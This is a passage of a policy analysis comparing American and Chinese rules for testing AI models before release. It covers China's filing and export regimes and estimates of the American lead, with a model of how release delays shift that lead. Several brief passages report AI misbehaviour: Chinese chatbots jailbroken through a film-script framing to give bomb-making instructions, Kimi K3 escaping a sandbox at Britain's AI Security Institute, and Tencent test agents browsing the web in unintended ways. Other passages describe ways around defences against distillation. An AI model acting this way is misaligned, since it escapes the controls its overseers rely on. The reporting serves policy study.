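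The confidential summaries of risks from in-house use are a more serious worry, because they may describe models that no outsider has seen and so could help China judge the internal gap. California and New York exempt the summaries from public records requests and require their agencies to restrict access, but the exemption doesn't prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The trade groups warned that California's emergency services office would have to protect this information from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". From 2027, agencies in three states will hold such documents, and a thief would need to get into only one of them. How much a theft would reveal depends on how much detail companies include, and a summary of a risk assessment is far less useful than the model itself.

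### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on any provider, American or Chinese, that offers general-purpose models in the EU. By default, the act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Regulators can also consider other signs of a model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

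The European rules give Chinese companies no formal advantage within Europe, although enforcement could be uneven. An American company slowed by the European duties can launch at home first and in Europe later. Delaying a launch in California is harder, because several of the leading developers and many of their customers are there.

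## What Chinese developers must do before release

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it and file with a regulator, which no federal law in the United States requires. The third premise of the argument against testing rules, that Chinese developers bear no equal burden, is therefore wrong for these chatbots. It is much closer to the truth for models offered abroad, where Chinese developers compete with American ones.

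### A chatbot's route to the Chinese public

The basic law for a Chinese company that wants to offer people in China a chatbot built on its own model is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people.

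The company starts by testing its own product. A national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that summarizes the standard, lists these steps:

- Reviewers check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and software checks a 10% sample, of which more than 98% must pass.
- The company puts 1,000 test questions to the model, from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
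- It asks 300 questions from a second bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.

A model can therefore pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and responds to 15 forbidden questions in the second. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also gives the 95% figure and adds that at least 96% of the training data must be "safe". The 95% threshold is fairly well supported, but the sizes of the question banks come only from the vendor's summary.

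A company that tests its own model can pass even if the model falls short of these percentages. A model that refuses only 93% of all such questions has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. If the company tried ten new samples, it would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that repeats the test with its own questions would catch many of the models that pass this way.

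The company then files through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator completes the filing. The live service must display the model's name and filing number. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration, which local offices handle. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) notes that registration normally avoids a review of the underlying model's training data.

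A company that skips the filing risks losing access to China's generative AI users, who numbered more than 700 million at the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). In 2025 the regulator ran a national campaign whose targets included unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 noncompliant AI agents by June of that year.

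#### How many services, and how long they wait

The latest official count is in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a Cyberspace Administration of China notice dated 20 November. The June figures below come from *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) and the August figures from ABC Color, both of which cite the regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
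| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| End of August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures are reliable counts of completed procedures, and the totals are consistent from one notice to the next. But they aren't counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services. They also leave out applications that failed or are still pending.

The Chinese regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, or about 65 a month. CAISI, the American government's testing center, averaged about two evaluations a month up to May 2026. The Chinese regulator can probably handle so many filings because the companies do most of the testing.

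The notice gives no waiting times. The clearest reported delay is from 2023, when Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished writing the rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That delay is a poor guide to how long a filing takes now that the rules exist, but it shows that Beijing was willing to let its companies wait for months just after ChatGPT had put them behind.

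The notice also suggests that updates may take less time to release than new services. It lists only one service that changed its filing details in those two months, although Chinese developers revise their models often. Either they filed the new versions as new services, or many updates didn't require a change to the filing.

### What the tests look for

The process is mainly meant to control what chatbots tell people. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* describes how a chatbot must pass an "ideological test" before it goes public and how data is filtered to remove politically sensitive content. Material that counts as unsafe includes subversion of the state, violence, discrimination and unlawful use of someone's image.

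Some of these requirements overlap with safety in the American sense. Researchers outside China told the newspaper that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people toward self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said recent testing found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak in English than American ones. For example, a user may get bomb-making instructions by asking for them as part of a film script.

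The reported pass marks cover only a model's training text and the text it produces. They include no tests like those OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra for hacking, biology and evasion, so a model could refuse every forbidden question in the bank and still be very capable at hacking.

Even the content rules may be looser in practice than on paper. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, an introduction to the translated standard, Georgetown University's research center CSET doubts that the stricter provisions can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies release models and how fiercely they compete. MacCarthy, however, thinks China could easily adapt its review system to restrict dangerous models. The offices, filing procedure and penalties already exist, so Beijing would mainly need new tests and people who can judge the results. Finding those people may be harder than developing the tests, as CAISI's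 staffing troubles suggest.

### Where the filing rules stop

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A company that sells API access to Chinese customers should therefore expect to file. The rules generally don't cover internal research or use by the company's own employees.

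Publishing a model's weights (the parameters that anyone can then download and run) doesn't seem to trigger the duty to file. That duty belongs to whoever offers the service in China, including a company that downloads an open-weight model and deploys it independently. A chatbot or API that only foreigners can use is outside the measures' territorial scope.

The filing delays a chatbot's release to the Chinese public, but not the publication of the model's weights. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model on 1 March and its filing takes 90 days, an invented figure. The developer could publish the weights on 1 March, and programmers in California could start using them that day. Only the Chinese public would have to wait until 30 May for the chatbot. Anyone who measures the public gap by testing released models would date this one to 1 March, so the filing would add nothing to China's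 measured lag.

The filing still takes staff time, and a company that earns most of its money at home may lose revenue while it waits. Filtering the training data could also make a model worse. Mint suggests that Chinese developers could find it harder to keep up with American models as AI systems grow more sophisticated, though Chinese models have so far scored well in international rankings despite the censorship.

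### The export rules of October 2026

China has also started to regulate the release of models abroad. According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. MacCarthy concluded that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* was more cautious, noting that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed, apparently for business reasons, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had continued to publish theirs.

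The draft that followed on 16 October was milder than MacCarthy expected. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the core technology of a large model, weights included, would need an export license if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
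- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four models had reached the second threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third threshold is so vague that it could cover many other models.

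For open-weight releases, however, the commerce ministry proposes automatic licenses, issued almost as soon as the company files. The ministry also told reporters that the controls on large models would not cover foreign access through APIs, apps and websites, according to its answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A developer that installs a covered model on a foreign customer's own servers would need a license.

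The draft would ban some exports outright. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI that is highly successful at generating and executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. This ban is closer to American concerns about dangerous capabilities than anything in the filing process. But it would cover only exports, so a Chinese company could build such a system and use it in China without violating it.

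Under the part of the package already in force, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, stresses that this registration is separate from the proposed licensing. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and published models by the evening of 22 October, according to a state media account in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). If that is accurate, registration took them six days at most. However, state media had an obvious reason to pick cases that went smoothly, and two companies are a small sample.

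Colville asks whether the automatic licenses will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open models. Thorbecke's answer, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, is that Beijing is letting models out for now while making clear that it can stop them. The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the rules as unsettled. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the list becomes final, because technology that is already public would be exempt. The new controls could therefore speed up Chinese releases for a few months.

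### Tests for catastrophic risks

In September 2024, a government-backed Chinese framework warned of a loss of control over AI, which might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, a national standards committee, adds the concern in its preface that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves, and covers the risks of AI agents in an appendix. The framework offers guidance but sets no fixed test that a model must pass before release, and it still calls innovation and development the first priority.

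Binding rules may follow. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, CNA reports. China is also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said would be the first of its kind in the world. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

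Chinese developers have begun to test for these risks themselves, though safety reports have been rare. In an analysis cited by Thorbecke, 3.6% of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, came with a safety report from the developer. That is about 31 reports in the more than five years up to 15 September 2026.

Tencent's release of Hy4 on 4 November looks a lot like an American launch. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive material and had its own specialists look for signs that it could help with hacking or dangerous biology. The company planned to publish the weights later, together with a safety report. Hy4's 81-page system card includes evaluations by outsiders, which Thorbecke says no major Chinese developer had published before.

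Other companies took partial measures. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing its weights in stages. Staged publication is a voluntary delay, like those of American developers, though nobody has published its length.

The American companies' incidents in the summer of 2026 may have encouraged this, but Chinese companies had incidents too. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended.

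Thorbecke thinks the new research undermines the argument that America can't slow down because of China. The research does weaken the claim that Chinese developers are indifferent to safety. But the tests are voluntary, so a developer that falls behind could drop them to catch up, and no Chinese rule on catastrophic risk appears to stop it from releasing a model without them.

### American rules and Chinese models

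American rules mostly don't apply to Chinese models used in the United States, so American developers currently don't get equal treatment even in their home market. The California and New York safety laws cover foreign companies, but no released Chinese model is thought to have reached their threshold of 10^26 operations. Because Chinese developers have less computing power, these laws currently bind the leading American developers but not their Chinese rivals.

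CAISI has examined at least two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evaluators can download an open-weight model and study it without the developer's cooperation. An evaluation that starts when the weights are published can't delay their release, but it can warn American customers about weaknesses. A Chinese developer that ignores the findings loses only the customers who care about them, unless Congress or a federal agency uses the findings as grounds for a restriction.

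Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would ban open-weight models developed in China from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The ban would apply whether or not a model was safe, so it would give Chinese developers no reason to test. Private companies could still use Chinese models, as many already do. MacCarthy mentions Airbnb and DoorDash, and cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models.

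He would rather hold all models to the same safety tests. An American agency has little power over Chinese developers, so he would apply the rule to companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers and Hugging Face. They could host a foreign open model only after it had passed American certification for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

This would probably work for big businesses, which like to buy from a cloud provider and would worry about breaking the law. It would work less well for hackers, who could get the weights from a server in another country. It also would not equalize conditions in third countries. If certification took 30 days and American developers had to wait for it before releasing a model anywhere, a business in Brazil could use a new Chinese model at once but would have to wait a month for an American one. A rule that applied only to releases in the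 United States would avoid this, but Brazilian companies would then get American models before American companies did.

### How Beijing might respond to American restraint

In public, Beijing treats American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026 and the heads of rival companies agreed, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. Global Times, another state outlet, wrote of a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

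A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that Amodei's plan is only about safety, because it would also limit the chips China can buy. A domestic American testing rule would be easier to defend because it would require nothing of China, but for that reason it would give Beijing nothing to reciprocate.

The official statements leave some room for cooperation. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and wanted the United Nations to play the main role. Beijing also has its own reasons to worry. The minister of state security warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and the ruling party, which censors chatbots, is unlikely to want AI it can't control.

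*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) theorizes that Chinese leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert it when they feel strong. They gave companies more freedom after ChatGPT appeared, and they grew more confident after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. If this pattern holds, an American slowdown that let China catch up might lead Beijing to regulate more, which would restore some of the lost American lead. The October export rules fit the theory, since they came after a summer in which Chinese companies narrowed the gap.

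It would be risky to base American policy on China's controls on AI. The control that Singer and Sheehan describe is largely ideological, and more censorship at home wouldn't necessarily slow the best Chinese laboratories. They also warn that a weak economy is now pushing Beijing to loosen control, which makes its next moves harder to predict. If Beijing wants growth, it might well see an American pause as an opportunity.

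The two governments could instead agree to act together. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When the presidents met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. The Chinese summary had only one line on the subject, about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions testing before release or equal waiting periods.

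An agreement on waiting periods would also be hard to check. Each side can see when the other's companies release a model, but not when they finished it. A developer in either country could claim to have waited 30 days before releasing a model it had finished only a week earlier.

### Comparing the burdens

How much a Chinese developer must do before release depends on how its model reaches users. The last column of the table covers models that meet the proposed thresholds, and it combines the registration requirement already in force with the draft licensing rules.

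| Route to users | Safety assessment and filing | October 2026 export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or API in China | Yes | No |
| Chatbot or API for users abroad only | No | Outside the proposed licensing |
| Weights published for anyone | Apparently not | Registration now, automatic license proposed |
| Model installed on a foreign customer's servers | No | Registration now, license proposed |
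| Use by the developer's own staff in China | Generally not | No |

In the first row, China is stricter than the United States because its tests are mandatory, while the American review of frontier models is voluntary. In the next two rows, where most of the competition with American developers takes place, a Chinese company faces at most a few days of paperwork. An American rule with a 30-day review window would impose a longer wait on those routes, so critics are right that it would be a one-sided burden. That criticism doesn't apply to a disclosure rule like California's, which delays a release about as little as Chinese export registration seems to.

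The burdens also differ in purpose. An American developer that spends a month testing for hacking ability learns about a danger that could hurt its customers. A Chinese developer that spends a month testing politically sensitive questions also loses time, but that work doesn't reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The two months are equivalent only to someone who cares about the race and not about what testing prevents.

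The American lead already reflects China's filing system, so a Chinese delay that could offset a new American one would most likely come from the export list. If Beijing replaced automatic licenses with 30-day case-by-case reviews, Chinese open models would reach foreign users a month later, and the American lead would look larger to outside testers. But the developer's own engineers would have the model throughout the review, and its Chinese customers could be using it too.

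## What a release delay does to the American lead

A delay of a month or two would use up much of a three-month American lead over China but only a small part of a nine-month one. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 include both figures, partly because they measure different things.

### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch lists models by release date, so these figures estimate the gap between publicly released models.

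Other researchers compare different models or different skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment separated public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones, according to *China is having another AI moment* in Hindustan Times.

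| Source | Models and tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, general index | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models since January 2026, same index | 4 on average |
| AISI | Closed and open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Closed and open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Tveit Ihle | American and Chinese models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
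| Tveit Ihle | American and Chinese models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

The estimates for open-weight models don't quite compare China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are only mostly Chinese and Alibaba has kept its best model closed. Epoch's seven-month average also covers a longer period, in which the gap was sometimes much wider than in 2026. AISI's estimate was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since come down.

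Public tests probably make Chinese models look better than they are. Tveit Ihle says Chinese developers appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, and an American government study from May found a gap similar to the one on his private tests. Developers' own claims may also be too favorable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot called its Kimi K3 comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment found it about six months behind on hacking.

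scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that estimates of the gap also jump around because new models come out only every few weeks or months. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from February, the backward-looking gap is four months, and it grows to six by August unless a better Chinese model comes out. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, which can only be forecast. The think tank IAPS expected a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic was already giving a small group access to Mythos Preview by June 2026, so the forecast implies a forward-looking gap of at least eight months.

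Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. The open-weight models Epoch studied trailed the frontier by 8 points on average. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so an 8-point gap should equal a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch measured a lag of four months. This is probably because American models improve in jumps, so a Chinese model can match a fairly recent release and still score far below the newest one.

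Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the lowest estimates of the American lead, two to three months. The Next Web (2026) reports that the gap has "collapsed to 2.7%", but that figure compares scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and can't be converted into months. By late November the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months, and gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on one general index. A recent change to that index's tests had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

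Comparing models by release date understates the American lead. American developers often use their best models in-house for months before releasing them, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate of the lead. The two months are the author's personal estimate, but if they are about right, the lead in internal models is around nine months.

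### Computing power and drafting

The main reason for the lead is probably computing power. The ChinaTalk analysis cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank whose chip figures Scott Alexander used, that leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much AI computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP looked at how capabilities had grown with computing power in the past and concluded that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch measures.

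80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of the American advantage is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead without distillation, in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

Four times as many chips would take away two doublings, or 6.5 months of the lead. By the same formula, a big cut in computing power shortens the lead less than one might expect. If American developers gave up half of theirs, they would lose 3.25 months. The ChinaTalk analysis concludes that restrictions on computing power would take away a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

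IFP's result depends heavily on the ratio it starts from. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold American advantage, which at 3.25 months per doubling is worth about 7.5 months. That is only slightly more than the gap Epoch measured, which would leave almost no difference for distillation to explain. However, the fivefold figure compares the two countries, while IFP's ratio compares their leading developers and is probably more useful for frontier models. Individual companies can be even further apart. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

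It also matters which gap one compares with the 13 months. An advantage in computing power should affect what developers can build, whether or not they have released it. Subtracting an internal gap of nine months from the 13, instead of a public gap of seven, leaves four months for distillation and all other kinds of drafting, rather than 6.5.

The evidence on distillation is thin. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The experiment didn't measure how much a large model already near the frontier can learn from a competitor that is trying to stop it. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many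 outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation is therefore unlikely to shorten the American lead by a fixed number of months.

IFP's method could also credit distillation with progress that Chinese developers made themselves, since they may be better at getting results from few chips. ChinaTalk's author doubts this, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that there is no reason to expect companies with little computing power to find better algorithms sooner. American companies can run more experiments, and they benefit when a Chinese company publishes a clever method. Still, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate homegrown progress from distillation, even though the paper generally presents copying as alarming.

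Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a few months since early 2025. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute thinks a repeated cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. But the lag would also stay steady if both countries' models were improving independently at the same rate.

Drafting includes more than distillation. American developers pay high prices for the newest training data and reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which models practice). Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese lag to waiting for these exclusive deals to end. Chinese companies can also read American research, hire people who have seen it, or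 steal secrets. ChinaTalk's author therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

### Chip controls and defenses against distillation

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls, according to 80,000 Hours. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. China's leading developers are at less than a fiftyfold disadvantage because they also use American chips. They buy some legally, including over a million gaming and design graphics cards in 2026, and smugglers bring in others. But they mostly rent time on chips in other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore.

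In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved against this last route with a rule covering certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai may have to postpone GLM-5.5 from November to early 2027 or beyond. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it might need more than a year between major releases instead of six months, according to someone who knows how the company operates.

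By the formula above, halving the Chinese developers' computing power would add 3.25 months to the lead, or about 1.6 months if distillation still recovered half. Even the lower figure is more than a 30-day review could subtract. Both figures assume that enforcement works, and there is some evidence that it can. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country started requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

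Researchers disagree about how export controls have affected the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits them with helping to create the seven-month lead and predicts that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. Asia Society objects that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. Both could be partly right, because the gap might have narrowed faster without controls. Huawei may fill some of China's chip shortage by 2027. But according to specifications in Tom's Hardware, its planned Ascend 950DT will do only about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin R200.

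American developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses to answer. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defenses, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

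Some ways around the defenses against distillation already exist. Proxy services, known in China as transfer stations, resell access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action, even if the reasoning is hidden. Distillers can choose requests that target a particular skill, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, and several of the largest campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted coding.

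### What a delay does to the public and internal gaps

Suppose the public gap is seven months and a rule postpones every American release by *d* months while development continues as before. Let *s* be the share of that delay that Chinese developers suffer too (the fraction called *f* earlier). American releases then come *d* months later and Chinese ones *s* × *d* months later, so:

- public gap = 7 − (1 − *s*)*d*
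- growth of the internal gap = *s* × *d*

| Delay *d* (months) | Chinese share *s* | Public gap (months) | Growth of internal gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The table shows added delay, so a 30-day review that runs alongside other launch work may count as much less than a month. If the review adds a full month, the public gap shrinks by at most one month. That is less than the difference between Epoch's estimate and Mozilla's, so researchers would have trouble detecting the change. But an added delay of three months would cut the gap from seven months to four if *s* is zero, and four months is the smallest gap that Epoch has recorded.

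The internal gap never shrinks in this model. If Chinese developers depend on American releases at all, the gap grows, because American engineers keep working with models that their Chinese competitors can't yet query. According to the ChinaTalk analysis, release delays will therefore likely sustain the internal gap and perhaps widen it.

Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She infers from their policies that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Someone who holds that view will object to losing half a month of the public gap, however large the gap is.

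### How much of the delay Chinese developers would share

Measuring how far behind Chinese models are today doesn't give the value of *s*. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point about deliberate slowdowns. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from the United States.

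The value of *s* depends on how the copying works. It is 1 if Chinese developers can match an American model only a fixed time after its release, because each month of delay then delays them by a month too, and 0 if they learn nothing from American releases.

IFP's estimate fits a middle value of *s*. On their own, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind the best American models. Suppose distillation closes half the gap between that position and the best model they can query. If American companies released every model without delay, Chinese developers would be 6.5 months behind. If every American release came three months late, the best model they could query would be three months old, so the gap would be ten months. Distillation would recover five of those months, leaving them eight months behind. The three-month delay would therefore set them back 1.5 months, so *s* would be 0.5.

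ChinaTalk gives an example closer to 1. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold their models back six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead may hardly change. That seems optimistic, because Chinese developers could spend those six months getting more out of older American models while continuing their own research.

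A release delay affects only the kinds of drafting that need a released model. A supplier's exclusive contract with an American developer might end on the same date whether or not the developer has launched its model. Smugglers can bring in chips during a review, and a spy could steal an unreleased model. So Chinese developers would lose less from a late release than the total value of drafting.

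Some evidence suggests that new American releases matter to Chinese developers. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its distillation traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, according to SCSP. Anthropic also says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. These are allegations by a competitor, and the number of messages doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. But if the MiniMax report is accurate, the company probably expected to learn more from the new model than from the old one. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after an American launch.

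There is also evidence for a low *s*. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start at reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress, and predicts no collapse or substantial slowdown if the Chinese companies lost access to American models. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, though it has an obvious interest in saying so, as Anthropic does in emphasizing copying.

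The share probably varies a lot between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to treating the whole country as copiers on the basis of Anthropic's accusations against three companies in February. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* says that shortages of computing power constrain startups in particular, so they may have more reason to distill. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, he argued that copying Claude could help the company close the gap but would make it hard to surpass its rivals.

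These differences matter because the best Chinese model determines the gap. If a three-month American delay held back every Chinese startup by three months but ByteDance not at all, and ByteDance was already level with the startups, *s* would be close to 0 for the country as a whole. ByteDance had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March 2026.

A developer that depends on copying would also have more trouble as it got closer. Once it had caught up with the best released American model, it would have nothing better to copy. *America First* therefore doubts that dependent followers would take the lead if public American models slowed down. The value of *s* may rise toward 1 as the public gap approaches zero, so the formula probably exaggerates the damage from very long delays.

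Defenses against distillation, by contrast, lower *s*. If they worked perfectly, Chinese developers would get nothing from American releases and would lose nothing when those releases came late, but the American lead would be larger to begin with. With a 13-month public gap and *s* at 0, a three-month delay would leave ten months. With a seven-month gap and *s* at 0.5, it would leave 5.5. Better defenses would therefore mean that each month of delay reduced the lead by more, but the United States would still be further ahead after the delay.

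A value of about 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, but the evidence can't rule out much lower or higher values. It would help to know whether Chinese releases tend to be delayed after American ones are. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted only 19 days, which is too short to tell.

### When delays add up

The model treats *d* as one fixed delay. Whether that is realistic depends on what the company can do while it waits. If engineers work on the next AI model throughout the review, a 30-day window makes every release 30 days late, but the time between releases stays the same.

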